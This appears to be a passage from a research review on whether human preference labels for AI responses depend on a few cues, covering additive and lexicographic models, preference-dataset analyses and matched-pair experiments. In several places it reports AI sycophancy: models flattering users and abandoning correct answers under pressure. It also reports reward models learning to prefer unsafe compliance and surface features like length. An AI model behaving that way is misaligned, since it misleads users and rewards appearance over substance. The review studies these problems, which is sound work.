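Noise narrows the gaps further. If the judge in the first row errs at random on a fifth of the pairs, a formula with the right weights will match 80% of the choices and one with equal weights will match 76%. Telling the two formulas apart takes a lot of data, and more if the researcher doesn't know how often the judge errs.

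*On heuristic and linear models of judgment* (Hogarth and Karelaia, 2006) compares five sensible rules on tasks with three cues, including weighted adding, equal weights, take-the-best and reliance on a single cue. The rules gave different answers in only 8% to 30% of cases. Hogarth and Karelaia note that a linear formula can model a person's judgments even if the person doesn't use one. They also describe a simulation by other researchers with 21 options and six attributes. When the attributes differed in importance, a single attribute captured at least 90% of an option's total value. When the attributes were negatively correlated, so that an option strong on one was usually weak on another, an equal-weight formula did better the more attributes it included, so short formulas are safest where there are few trade-offs.

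A linear formula can also reproduce a rule that involves no weighing. Kohli and Jedidi (2005), in *Probabilistic Subset Conjunction*, study shoppers who accept any product that meets some minimum number of criteria. For example, a shopper might accept any laptop that meets at least two out of three. A logistic regression that weights the criteria equally and puts the cut-off between one and two criteria met would predict every decision, so we can't infer how the shopper decides from how well the regression fits.

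### Shoppers ranking phones and computers

Market researchers want to know which features decide a purchase. They usually fit an additive model, in which each feature contributes some value and the customer prefers the product with the highest total. Two papers from 2007 fitted lexicographic rules to the same kind of data to test whether they did as well as the additive model.

Yee, Dahan and colleagues (2007), in *Greedoid-Based Noncompensatory Inference*, had 339 students judge 32 smartphones that differed in seven features, including price, brand, size and whether the phone flipped open. Some ranked all 32. Others first picked the phones they would consider, usually six or seven, and ranked only those. After a short IQ test to clear their memories, everyone ranked two new sets of four phones, and the researchers held back these rankings to test predictions.

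Yee and colleagues fitted a lexicographic rule to each person, which was an ordered list of feature values to accept or reject. A student might first reject every phone that cost $499, then prefer flip phones among those remaining, then small ones. Yee and colleagues compared this rule with two additive models, one with unrestricted weights and one in which no weight could be more than four times any other. They included the second because unrestricted weights can imitate a lexicographic rule, as weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 do. They also reanalysed older data in which 201 people had rated 16 computers described by 13 two-valued features.

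| | Phones | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs predicted by the lexicographic rule | 74.5% | 79.0% |
| Held-out pairs predicted by the additive model, free weights | 74.3% | 82.7% |
| Held-out pairs predicted by the additive model, capped weights | about 70% | 66.4% |
| People for whom the lexicographic rule did at least as well as free weights | 49% | 62% |
| People for whom it did at least as well as capped weights | 57% | 75% |

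In another test, the lexicographic rule identified the student's favourite out of four phones 59.7% of the time, compared with 54.9% for free weights. The two did almost equally well with the computers.

Yee and colleagues mainly conclude that a lexicographic rule predicts at least as well as the capped additive model for more than half of the people, but this result depends on the cap. Someone who cares ten times as much about price as about the colour of the case is still making trade-offs, but the capped model cannot represent this person and will predict their choices badly. For phones, the additive model became more accurate as the researchers loosened the cap. They reasonably took this as a sign that people either process some features lexicographically or give them very large weights. The result does not settle which explanation is right, but both imply that a few features dominate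 many people's choices.

Kohli and Jedidi (2007), in *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants*, conclude from data on personal computers that two thirds of their participants used some kind of lexicographic rule, though only one in five used the standard kind. Yee and colleagues describe the data as ratings of 16 laptops with five features by 69 people, and report that a lexicographic model reproduced 93% of the pairs, compared with 95% for an additive model. The two thirds appear to be the people for whom the difference between the models wasn't statistically significant. With only 16 laptops per person, a real difference could easily be missed, so a nonsignificant result doesn't show that someone used a lexicographic rule.

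Kohli and Jedidi also had no held-out choices. This matters because a rule with a long list of features to accept or reject can fit chance patterns in the data. In the phone study, the lexicographic rule reproduced 95.5% of the pairs that Yee and colleagues had fitted it to, but only 74.5% of new ones.

The lists may be more useful for reward learning than the comparison between models. The most common entry, rejecting phones at $499, was among the first three for 49% of the students and came first for 26%. Preferring a flip phone came first for 10%, and preferring a small phone came first for another 10%. Having a keyboard was an early reason to accept a phone for about 17% of students and an early reason to reject one for 7.5%. Each student's choices may have depended on only a few features, but those features differed from person to person, as they did among Banavar and Bansak's respondents.

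Yee and colleagues also mention a study of cameras by Gilbride and Allenby, which estimated that 58% of people screened out cameras on one feature, 33% on two and 2% on three, while 8% did no screening. Screening only determines which cameras people consider further, so these figures don't show that people use only a few cues to choose among the rest. Someone who rejects every camera above a certain price may then weigh a dozen features of those left.

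As in the laboratory, the results depended on the task. The lexicographic rule predicted better than the capped model for 62% of the students who ranked all 32 phones, and for 50% of those who first chose which ones to consider. Ranking all the phones took more than twice as long when students couldn't sort them first, and the extra effort may have pushed them towards simpler rules. But the full rankings also gave the researchers many more pairs to fit, which could itself have helped the lexicographic rule.

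### Deciding who gets a kidney

In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) try to model how people decide as well as what they choose. Their data come from two studies in which people repeatedly chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. The first had 15 participants and described each patient by number of dependants, life gained from the transplant, alcoholic drinks per day and crimes committed. The second had 40 participants and used five features, including years on the waiting list and obesity. After cleaning, the data contained about 383 answers per person in the first study and 330 in the second. They fitted a separate model to each participant because moral judgments vary so much from person to person.

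The model has two stages. First the judge edits each feature. In earlier interviews, for example, some people had treated the number of dependants as a yes-or-no question and paid no attention to whether there was one or two. Others might ignore a feature, or feel that each extra year of life counts for less than the one before. Then the judge combines the edited features:

P(A chosen over B) = σ( Σ hᵢ(Aᵢ) − Σ hᵢ(Bᵢ) )

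Here Aᵢ is patient A's value on feature i, and hᵢ is the editing rule that turns it into a score. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with the reward equal to the sum of the edited features. When every hᵢ is a straight line, the model is ordinary logistic regression. In the fitted models, one feature could also change how the judge edited the others.

Cousins and colleagues tested the method on five simulated judges with known rules. One judge gave a patient a point for standing to gain more life than the other patient, a point for having any dependants and a point for having spent more than six years on the waiting list, with some random noise added. The fitted curves recovered both thresholds, which logistic regression could not do. Average accuracy over the five judges was .89 for the two-stage model and .85 for logistic regression.

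With real people, the two-stage model's advantage over logistic regression almost disappeared. The two-stage model predicted 90% of held-out choices in both studies, and logistic regression predicted 90% in the first and 89% in the second. The standard deviation of accuracy across people was about 5 or 6 percentage points. Each person's test set had about 100 pairs, so a difference of one percentage point is about one pair per person.

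This does not settle how people make these judgments. Even if people do edit features in the way the model supposes, a straight line predicts their choices nearly as well. One reason is that every feature in the first study had just three possible values, such as zero, one or two dependants. A judge who considers only whether there are any dependants scores these 0, 1 and 1, whereas a straight line might score them 0, 0.5 and 1. The two differ only on the middle value, which changes a choice only when the other features are close to balanced. A drift-diffusion model, a quite different account in which evidence builds up over time until it tips the decision, scored .89 and .88.

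The fitted curves are more suggestive than the accuracies. For one participant, they show that crimes hardly mattered, that a first dependant counted for much more than a second, and that life gained mattered only for patients with no dependants. This is a believable description of how a person might think, and it resembles what people said in the interviews. But for this participant the two-stage model's accuracy was .78, against .76 for logistic regression, and flexible curves fitted to fewer than 300 answers will have some bends however the person made the decisions. Cousins and colleagues say that the interpretations need testing with real users.

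The studies are even less informative about how many cues people use. Four or five features predicted about 90% of the choices, but the participants had no others to use, as in the laboratory experiments. Even the participant who ignored crimes used three of the four cues on the screen.

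## What predicts the labels in preference datasets

The participants in the kidney studies had four or five known cues to use. For a pair of chatbot answers, researchers have to find the cues before they can estimate any weights. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva and colleagues let a program find them, by learning how the two responses in a pair typically differ. They did this for seven datasets, including these five:

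- Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena): visitors to a website compare answers from two models and vote for one.
- HH-RLHF: crowdworkers for the AI company Anthropic choose between two replies.
- PRISM: 1,396 people talk to 21 models, often about contentious subjects, and rank the replies.
- Community Alignment: annotators in five countries choose among four replies.
- Reddit: the "responses" are comments, and the label says which comment got far more upvotes.

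### From two texts to a few named differences

The method has three steps, and the labels play no part in the first two.

The first step uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts, with similar lists for texts with similar content. Movva and colleagues computed an embedding of 1,536 numbers for each of the two responses in a pair and subtracted one from the other. The result contains information about how the responses differ, but a person couldn't say what any individual number means. So they trained a sparse autoencoder on these differences. It converts the 1,536 numbers into 32 feature values, sets most of them to zero, and is trained to rebuild the original numbers from the rest. They set it to keep an average of four features per pair, so it rebuilds the numbers most accurately if each feature captures a common kind of difference.

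Suppose a user asks for help planning a weekend in Porto. Response A is a bulleted list of eco-friendly hotels, and response B describes the famous sights in two paragraphs. The autoencoder might give this pair a large positive value for sustainability, because A focuses on it more, a negative value for prose, because B uses more of it, and zero for nearly every other feature.

In the second step, a language model looks at five pairs with very high values on a feature and describes what sets the responses apart, for example "uses emojis". A second model then applies the description to 300 other pairs. If its answers don't correlate significantly with the feature's values, the feature is dropped from the analysis. About 20 of the 32 features passed this check in a typical dataset.

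The third step brings in the labels, with one logistic regression per feature:

P(A chosen) = σ(α + βⱼzⱼ + γℓ)

Here zⱼ is the pair's value on feature j, and ℓ is the difference in word count. Movva and colleagues included ℓ because they already knew that length predicts many labels. They report each effect as a change in win rate at equal length. An effect of +19 points, for instance, means that the response with more of the feature wins about 59.5% of the time and the other about 40.5%.

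### What a dataset can measure

Preference labels can show whether annotators care about a trait only if the responses being compared differ in that trait. If both responses were always equally polite, the labels would not show whether annotators care about politeness. Movva and colleagues therefore distinguish measurable preferences, which are the ways a dataset's responses differ, from expressed preferences, which are the differences that predict which response people chose.

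PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction, to start conversations about values, but the model responses vary in different ways. PRISM drew its replies from 21 models with a lot of randomness, and they differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment asked a single model for four replies with "diverse values", which share a style but differ in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or thrift. If refusals matter in PRISM and thrift matters in Community Alignment, that difference reflects how the responses were made as much as it reflects the annotators.

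The expressed preferences include some very large effects:

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate | Share of pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Arena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM | Gives an informative answer of several sentences | +44 | 23% |
| Community Alignment | Prose instead of lists | −48 | 16% |
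| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | Concise, direct advice | +31 | 19% |

Direct, relevant answers and structured formatting were the two things that annotators favoured fairly consistently across datasets.

The sustainability result is easy to misread from its description alone. Three quarters of Community Alignment's annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism is unlikely to explain it. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that most of the prompts had nothing to do with the environment. Someone who asked how to build a website, for example, got advice about web hosts that run on renewable energy. People were probably rejecting irrelevant answers, and sustainability was a sign of irrelevance because of how the model had produced "diverse" replies. A reward model could learn to penalise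 the topic itself, even when a user asks about solar panels.

A cue can also have a large effect but determine few labels. On Arena, the response that refuses wins only about 34.5% of the time, but this feature is present in only 16% of pairs. Someone who used only refusals to predict votes, and guessed on the remaining pairs, would be right about 52.5% of the time. Formatting has a smaller effect but varies in more pairs, and someone using only formatting would be right about 54% of the time. Predicting votes well therefore requires many such cues, each useful on some of the pairs.

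### How well the features predict

To test how well the features together predict the labels, Movva and colleagues fitted one regression on all of them. They compared its AUC with that of a regression on the full embedding difference and that of a three-billion-parameter reward model fine-tuned on the labels. They used the reward model's AUC to estimate how predictable the labels are.

| Dataset | Sparse features | Full embedding | Reward model | Sparse features' share of the reward model's gain over chance |
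|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

Chance is 0.5, so on average the features achieve 67% of the reward model's gain over chance and 84% of the embedding's. This is the best evidence so far for the prediction claim, and it's impressive for a model whose input has about four non-zero numbers per pair.

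But individual datasets range from 30% to 93%. The highest figure is for Arena, where the reward model does worst, so the features there explain nearly all of a rather small amount of predictive power. Accuracy is also modest in absolute terms. If the scores follow bell curves, an AUC of 0.672 corresponds to predicting about 62% of labels correctly, and 0.766 to about 70%. For comparison, pairs of OpenAI's labelers agreed about 73% of the time.

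Most of the missing third is signal that this embedding and a linear formula can't pick up. The sparse features trail the reward model by 0.094 on average, and a regression on all 1,536 numbers of the embedding still trails it by 0.063. Only the remaining 0.031 comes from reducing the embedding to a few features. The embedding probably misses things like factual errors, and it was computed from the responses alone, without the prompt. When Movva and colleagues let the prompt and the response interact, the embedding's AUC on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674, though the average over datasets hardly changed. The signal that the embedding misses might consist of one further cue, such as correctness, or of hundreds, so the missing third doesn't show how much of human judgment a few cues fail to capture.

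### What the number four refers to

Movva and colleagues chose the number of active features before training. They settled on four, out of 32 features in total, because larger numbers gave more redundant and less interpretable features and hardly improved prediction. That is a sensible reason, and the small gain in prediction is some evidence that the useful differences are few. But the settings affect how many cues there seem to be. On Community Alignment, an autoencoder with 32 features produced 24 distinct ones, while one with 128 produced 72. Movva and colleagues also expect that long responses may need more than four active features.

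More importantly, the four features describe how the two answers differ, not what the annotator noticed. The autoencoder's input doesn't include which answer won. Its active features might encode that one answer is longer, warmer, better formatted and less cautious, while the annotator noticed only that it got a date wrong. So four active features per pair is not evidence for the attention claim.

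One validation test used the explanations that some annotators in Community Alignment had written for their preferences. For 5,000 pairs, a language model checked whether the explanation mentioned any of the pair's four most active features. 60.4% of explanations did, compared with 33.3% when the check used four random inactive features. This large gap suggests that the method picks out differences people notice. However, a third of explanations matched features on which the responses didn't noticeably differ, so many of the 60.4% are presumably loose matches too. The matching rules also ignored direction, so an explanation that praised a response for mentioning sustainability would match a feature for leaving it out. And people naturally comment on whatever differs between two texts, whether or not it decided their choice.

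The number of features that predict the label varies by dataset. Of the features with reliable descriptions, 7 of 22 predicted it significantly on Arena, compared with 29 of 31 on Community Alignment. Sample size explains part of this difference, since Community Alignment is the largest of the datasets and small effects reach significance more easily there. But the difference remains when only effects of at least 10 percentage points are counted, with 4 of 22 on Arena and 14 of 31 on Community Alignment. These effects come from separate regressions, so overlapping features can each be credited with the same effect. For example, "prose instead of lists" and "prose without an outline or letter template" may well be the same cue. In a stricter test, Movva and colleagues put the ten strongest features for each of five datasets into a joint regression, and 47 of the 50 were still significant.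 About ten cues per dataset therefore have independent effects, which is many more than two or three but still few compared with everything one could say about a text.

These findings apply only to questions without a right answer. Movva and colleagues removed mathematics, coding and other objective questions, partly because they expected correctness to dominate the labels there and partly because the embedding was unlikely to capture it. If they are right, judgments on objective questions might come closest to depending on a single cue, correctness, but this method couldn't show it. They also stress that the effects are correlations. Testing whether a cue influences people's judgments requires an experiment that changes only that cue in a response.

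### Opposite preferences in different datasets

Each autoencoder learns its own features, so the lists can't be compared directly. Movva and colleagues therefore picked 12 general features and had a language model judge which response showed more of each, in 10,000 pairs from every dataset. Several features had opposite effects in different datasets, often with Arena and Reddit on one side and HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment on the other. Arena voters and Reddit users both liked jokes and informality, while the largest of the 12 effects in PRISM was a dislike of an informal tone. Reddit users liked responses that dwelt on harms and drawbacks, and Community Alignment's annotators did not.

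Refusals are the most important case. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers preferred responses that refused violent or illegal requests, whereas Arena users penalised refusals more than any other feature. Developers often mix preference datasets, and if they mixed these two, the opposing weights on refusal would partly cancel.

This kind of cancellation could also happen within one dataset if its annotators disagree. Community Alignment records who gave each label, so Movva and colleagues could estimate both the average weight on a feature and how much it varies between annotators. Annotators differed far more on prose versus lists than on any other feature. The average weight on prose was −0.37, with a standard deviation of 0.42 across annotators, which implies that about 18% prefer prose although the group as a whole clearly prefers lists. The next most divisive features had a standard deviation of only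 0.22. One of these was direct, practical suggestions, with an average weight of 0.39. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 96% of annotators prefer such suggestions.

The five most divisive features all had sizeable average weights, and the five least divisive had average weights near zero. There is little sign that strong opposing tastes cancelled out in the average, at least among the differences the autoencoder found. This gives some support for reading a pooled weight as a description of people, though it comes from one dataset whose annotators all worked under the same instructions.

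Movva and colleagues then gave each prolific annotator a personal weight for prose versus lists, learned from up to 16 of that person's conversations, and kept all other weights the same for everyone. AUC on the person's remaining conversations rose by up to 1.1%. The weight was learned faster from conversations whose responses differed most in formatting. The gain is small, but it came from adjusting one weight, and a developer might be willing to personalise formatting but not political content.

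### Changing a thousand labels

Movva and colleagues also used the refusal feature to test whether a cue found in the labels matters for a reward model trained on them. The feature was highest for pairs in which one model refused a toxic request and the other complied, often with explicit or harmful text. Voters overwhelmingly chose the response that complied. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a reward model on the relabeled data.

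Guessing would score 25% on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. The model trained on the original votes scored 8.9%, so it had learned to prefer unsafe answers quite reliably. When it was trained with 1,000 labels reversed, it scored 46.2%, and its results on the rest of the benchmark did not change detectably. The votes came from two Arena releases of roughly 100,000 and 140,000 comparisons before filtering, so a small part of the data had determined how the model rewarded safety.

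The experiment shows that the reward model learned the preference from those labels. It is less clear what the voters were responding to, because a response that complied with such a request usually both answered it and contained the forbidden material, while a refusal did neither. When Movva and colleagues removed every pair that contained an explicit refusal, the remaining votes favoured sexual content just as strongly, so dislike of refusals isn't the whole explanation.

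Reversing the same labels also changed Arena's rankings. The scores of 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Arena scores work like chess ratings, so a model with a 50-point lead wins about 57% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### How much one cue may contain

The sparse features captured only 30% of the reward model's gain on HH-RLHF, but an older analysis of the same dataset suggests that a short list of features can describe the crowdworkers' choices. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to judge which response in each of 15,000 pairs showed more of each of 23 features. A logistic regression on those judgments predicted 71.3% of held-out labels, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. With 1,000 test pairs, the difference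 is well within sampling error.

The comparison with Movva and colleagues is loose, because Sharma and colleagues used only the helpfulness part of the dataset. In the full dataset, a refusal can be a good answer to one prompt and a bad answer to another, which is hard to capture with a formula that doesn't take the prompt as input. But the main difference is probably in the features. Sharma and colleagues included features such as whether a response was better written or more truthful, which GPT-4 assessed after reading the whole conversation. Assessing such features takes a lot of judgment. In the extreme case, a single feature, "is the better response", would predict nearly every label and explain nothing. The number of cues needed to predict preferences therefore depends heavily on what counts as a cue.

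None of these rich features dominated. The strongest changed a response's probability of being preferred by about 6 percentage points. Four features of that strength, all favouring the same response, would raise the predicted probability from 50% to 72%. The regression's accuracy must therefore come from many modest weights, which is evidence against a sparse reward on this dataset.

Whether a response matched the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, and it drew the most attention. Sharma and colleagues took this as a sign that human feedback encourages sycophancy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreement is fine when the user is right. They had a language model grade how far each response agreed with the user's claims and, separately, whether the claims were valid. The preferred response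 was more often the more agreeable of the two than the less agreeable, by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Ties were the most common result in all three datasets.

The breakdown by type of claim is more informative than the averages:

| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
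| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Arena's voters favoured agreement most when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured disagreement in that case. Unlike the earlier regression, Bhattacharjee and colleagues' analysis did not hold other features fixed, so length or tone may account for part of these figures. Still, it's hard to see how one weight on "agrees with the user" could represent them. A reward that did would need separate weights for agreeing with true claims and with false ones, so agreement would count as several cues.

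### Letting a language model write the rules

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) searches explicitly for a short list of principles, at most n, that would lead a language model to reproduce a given set of labels. This reverses Constitutional AI, a training method in which a language model judges responses by written principles. A language model first proposes explanations for individual choices, such as "select the more polite output". The program groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group. A language model then applies each remaining principle to the data and votes for the first response, the second, or neither. The program ranks the principles by correct votes minus incorrect ones and keeps the best.

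Reproducing most labels with a handful of principles is only weak support for the prediction claim if the model applying them would choose mostly the same responses without them. On AlpacaEval, a dataset of 648 pairs with ordinary human preferences, GPT-4o agreed with the annotators about as well without any principles as with them. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed all the labels, so that the model's own preferences would lower its agreement. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels without principles and 66% with principles learned from 65 pairs, so the principles do carry information. But reversing the choices it made without principles would have given 73% agreement, so the principles carried less information about the labels than the model's own preferences did.

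Individual principles predicted the labels rather weakly. "Select the response that is overly lengthy" applied to 97% of Arena pairs and predicted the label correctly for 57.1% of them. A preference for numbered lists was correct 62.3% of the time on Arena and 71.6% on PRISM, but it applied to only 45.5% and 17.7% of pairs, respectively. A preference for neutrality over information was correct 58.0% of the time on PRISM and 40.8% on Arena, so its correlation with the labels also changed sign between datasets.

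Findeis and colleagues also wrote separate principles for two groups of PRISM annotators with unusual tastes. The first group's principles favoured conciseness, while the second group's often favoured more detail. They had only 30 pairs from the first group and 80 from the second. They also tested the principles on the pairs they had learned them from, so the principles are at best hypotheses about the groups. As they acknowledge, several lists of principles may fit a dataset equally well, and nothing shows that annotators followed any of them.

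Movva and colleagues compared the two methods by taking the ten strongest features from each on five datasets. In separate regressions, 43 of the 50 sparse-autoencoder features were significant, compared with 28 of the 50 written principles. When both sets were included in the same regression, 34 autoencoder features and 21 principles remained significant. Some principles therefore improved prediction even after accounting for each dataset's top ten autoencoder features, so those ten had not covered everything that predicts the labels. The written principles tended to be broader, such as answering with creativity and clarity, than the learned features, such as recommending luxury.

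### Cues a program can count

Other researchers restrict themselves to cues that need no judgment. In August 2024 LMSYS (2024), the group then running Chatbot Arena, introduced "style control" for its rankings. Arena scores models with a Bradley–Terry regression in which each model has one strength. Style control adds terms for how the two answers differ in style:

P(A wins) = σ(strength of A's model − strength of B's model + γ₁ × length difference + γ₂ × header difference + γ₃ × bold-text difference + γ₄ × list difference)

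The style weights capture the part of the votes associated with length and Markdown formatting, and the strengths are supposed to reflect the rest. The original version used only these four variables. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) states that the ranking code is now open source and that the site has logged every change of method since July 2025, so outsiders can check what the current ranking corrects for. A competing leaderboard controls for loading time as well as length and formatting, according to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025). People may prefer an answer because it appeared sooner, which an analysis of the text alone would not reveal.

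Style control assumes that a regression can separate style from substance. But the votes alone can't distinguish completeness from padding, so a model whose longer answers do cover more gets a corrected score that is too low. Movva and colleagues also control for length in their regressions. This makes the remaining effects easier to interpret, but it doesn't show that length was a bad reason to choose a response.

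Four hand-picked variables leave open whether other simple patterns matter. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate that search. A language model reads examples without labels and proposes surface patterns in the form of short programs, such as one that checks whether a response has more than 300 words. The patterns then have to predict the label on one part of the data and again on another. Ravuru and Srivastava ran this separately on the six parts of RewardBench 2:

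| Part of the benchmark | Significant patterns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 195 | Response much longer than the prompt: more often rejected |
| Focus | 163 | More than 300 words: more often rejected |
| Safety | 61 | Apologetic words: more often chosen |
| Math | 4 | "Step by step": more often chosen |
| Factuality | 3 | Section headers: more often chosen |
| Precise_IF | 0 | None |

Some of these associations are very strong. In the Safety part, responses with apologetic words had about 25 times higher odds of being chosen, whereas Arena's voters preferred responses without such words. Longer responses were less likely to be chosen in the Focus part, although the reverse is true in most human preference data. A reward model that had learned "longer is better" or "refusing is worse" from another dataset would do badly on these parts.

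Some of the 163 significant features in Focus measure the same cue. For example, the list includes more than 300 words, more than 350 words and more than ten times the length of the prompt, all of which measure length. Nine of the ten strongest patterns in Focus concern length or formatting. A long list of significant features can therefore come from very few cues, and a single broad feature like "better written" can cover many.

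Precise_IF tests whether a response follows exact instructions. Ravuru and Srivastava tried 95 patterns on it and none survived. They note that this could mean either that there is no surface signal or that their short programs couldn't express it. The task suggests a third possibility, that the cue changes from prompt to prompt. If one prompt asks for exactly three sentences and the next forbids commas, a single checkable cue could settle each comparison, yet no fixed pattern would predict the labels.

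## Experiments that change one cue and ask annotators again

The effects found in preference datasets are correlations. Arena's voters tend to choose answers with headings and lists, but those answers may also come from better models. If so, voters who ignored layout would produce the same pattern. A regression can correct only for differences that someone measured. An experimenter can instead write two versions of an answer that differ only in one cue and ask people to choose. If they reliably favour one version, the cue must be the reason.

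### A confident mistake

Suppose someone asks a chatbot when the Eiffel Tower opened. The right answer is 1889. A researcher writes four replies, which are either confident or hesitant and give either 1889 or 1899. She shows different pairs to different groups of people, with these (invented) results:

- Both replies are right: 70% choose the confident one.
- Both replies are hesitant: 90% choose the right one.
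- One reply is confident and wrong, the other hesitant and right: 45% choose the confident one.

The first result shows that tone affects choices when the facts are the same, and the second that people care about the date. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the confident tone raises a reply's score by 0.85 and the error lowers it by 2.20. If these effects were additive, 21% of people would choose the confident reply with the error. In fact 45% did, so the error lowers the score less when the tone is confident, perhaps because people don't notice it. To test this, the researcher could ask another group whether each reply contains an error.

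### Making the weaker answer longer

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen et al., 2026) had 51 practising lawyers judge legal work, such as memos and counter-arguments to a brief. A language model had written each piece to an "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" standard. When comparing two versions, the lawyers chose the one meant to be better 66.9% of the time. But that version was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons, so we can't tell from these choices whether quality or length mattered.

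Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 of their pairs again with the lengths reversed. Yang and colleagues kept the excellent text and had the model write a new version of the weaker one, longer than the excellent text by as much as the old version had been shorter. If the excellent text had 1,000 words and the weaker one 600, the new version would have about 1,400. The lawyers chose the excellent text in 43.7% of these pairs, down from 70.3% with the original lengths.

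To estimate how much of the original preference went with length, Yang and colleagues assume that being longer helps the excellent text as much as being shorter hurts it:

before = 50% + Q + L

after = 50% + Q − L

L is the part associated with length and Q is everything else. The estimates are L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0 points, so length accounts for about two thirds of the lawyers' original lean towards the excellent text. This fraction is rough, since the 95% confidence interval for the share not associated with length runs from 6% to 57%.

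The lawyers weren't simply choosing the longer text. Someone who always chose the longer text would have picked the excellent version almost every time at first and never after the reversal. The model may also have used the extra words to cover points that the shorter version missed, which would be a good reason to prefer the new text. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't distinguish this from a bias towards length.

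The size of the length difference seemed to matter little. In the original comparisons, the lawyers chose the better text in 64.0% of the pairs with the smallest length differences and 65.7% of those with the largest. This would make sense if they noticed which text was longer but not by how much, so length worked like the yes-or-no cues in laboratory experiments.

### Padding, jargon and lists

People reacted differently when the extra length was mostly padding. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4o to make answers longer and change nothing else. Because rewriting can itself leave traces, they also had the model shorten each long version, and they compared the two rewrites. They made 100 pairs this way for each of five cues: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

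People preferred the longer version only 33.7% of the time, while reward models scored it higher 60.1% of the time. Majority votes exaggerate the lean somewhat. If 39% of individual votes went to the longer version, it would win about 34% of the majorities. Even so, the result is the opposite of the lawyers' choices. The two findings are compatible if people like the information that longer answers usually contain but dislike length without it.

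The results for jargon show how misleading observed labels can be. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one response contained jargon, it was the chosen response 54.4% of the time. In the matched pairs, people chose the version with jargon only 20.9% of the time. One explanation is that jargon in ordinary responses tends to come with expertise, which people want.

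The training labels correctly showed that people prefer lists, but understated how strongly. The structured response won 65.5% of the time in the training data. In the matched pairs, the reward models chose it 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. The two sources used different prompts and annotators, so the effect sizes aren't strictly comparable.

### More flattery is not always better

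People chose the flattering version in about half of Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs. They may not have cared about flattery, or half may have liked it and half disliked it. Either explanation would produce votes that look random, so the raters' agreement doesn't show which is right. Agreement was 74.1%, counting a unanimous vote as 100% and a two-to-one vote as 67%. Three people choosing at random would score 75% if they never answered "tie", and slightly less if they did.

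Two newer studies suggest that the amount of flattery matters. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) randomly assigned people to one of four versions of the same model. One was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic. The fourth had no special instructions. In one study, 200 people discussed policy questions with the model. In another, 198 people received its feedback on emails they had written.

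Participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. But they rated the sycophantic versions no better than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users a good deal. With only about 50 people per version in each study, a modest difference could have gone undetected. The accuracy-first version was much less likely to give up a correct answer under pressure. When simulated users repeatedly challenged the models on a test of truthfulness, its accuracy was 81.9%, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one.

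Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, tested five levels of validation, from criticising the user to glorifying the user's point of view. About 500 people read about personal conflicts and another 500 about conflicts at work. Each conflict came with an AI response at one of the five levels. Trust and perceived competence rose with validation at first, then fell as it became excessive.

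If choices follow the same curve, the result of a matched pair will depend on which two levels of validation the experimenter picks. People would seem to like validation if the experimenter compared criticism with mild support, but to dislike it if the experimenter compared mild support with gushing praise. A reward with a single linear weight on validation would be wrong about one of these comparisons.

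Many flattery experiments change the assistant's position as well as its tone. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) randomly assigned 800 people to a model that treated their actions as justified or to one that treated them as unjustified. Someone who prefers the first model may be reacting to its verdict rather than to flattery.

### Confident answers and unnoticed errors

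The idea that a confident tone hides errors goes back to one of the earliest experiments of this kind on language models. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make models write 1,500 answers in an assertive, cautious, simple, complex or normal style. One group of crowd workers rated overall quality, and another marked specific errors, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked a sample of 300 answers themselves, about 60 for each style.

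| Style | Answers crowd workers marked as factually wrong | Answers the researchers marked as factually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
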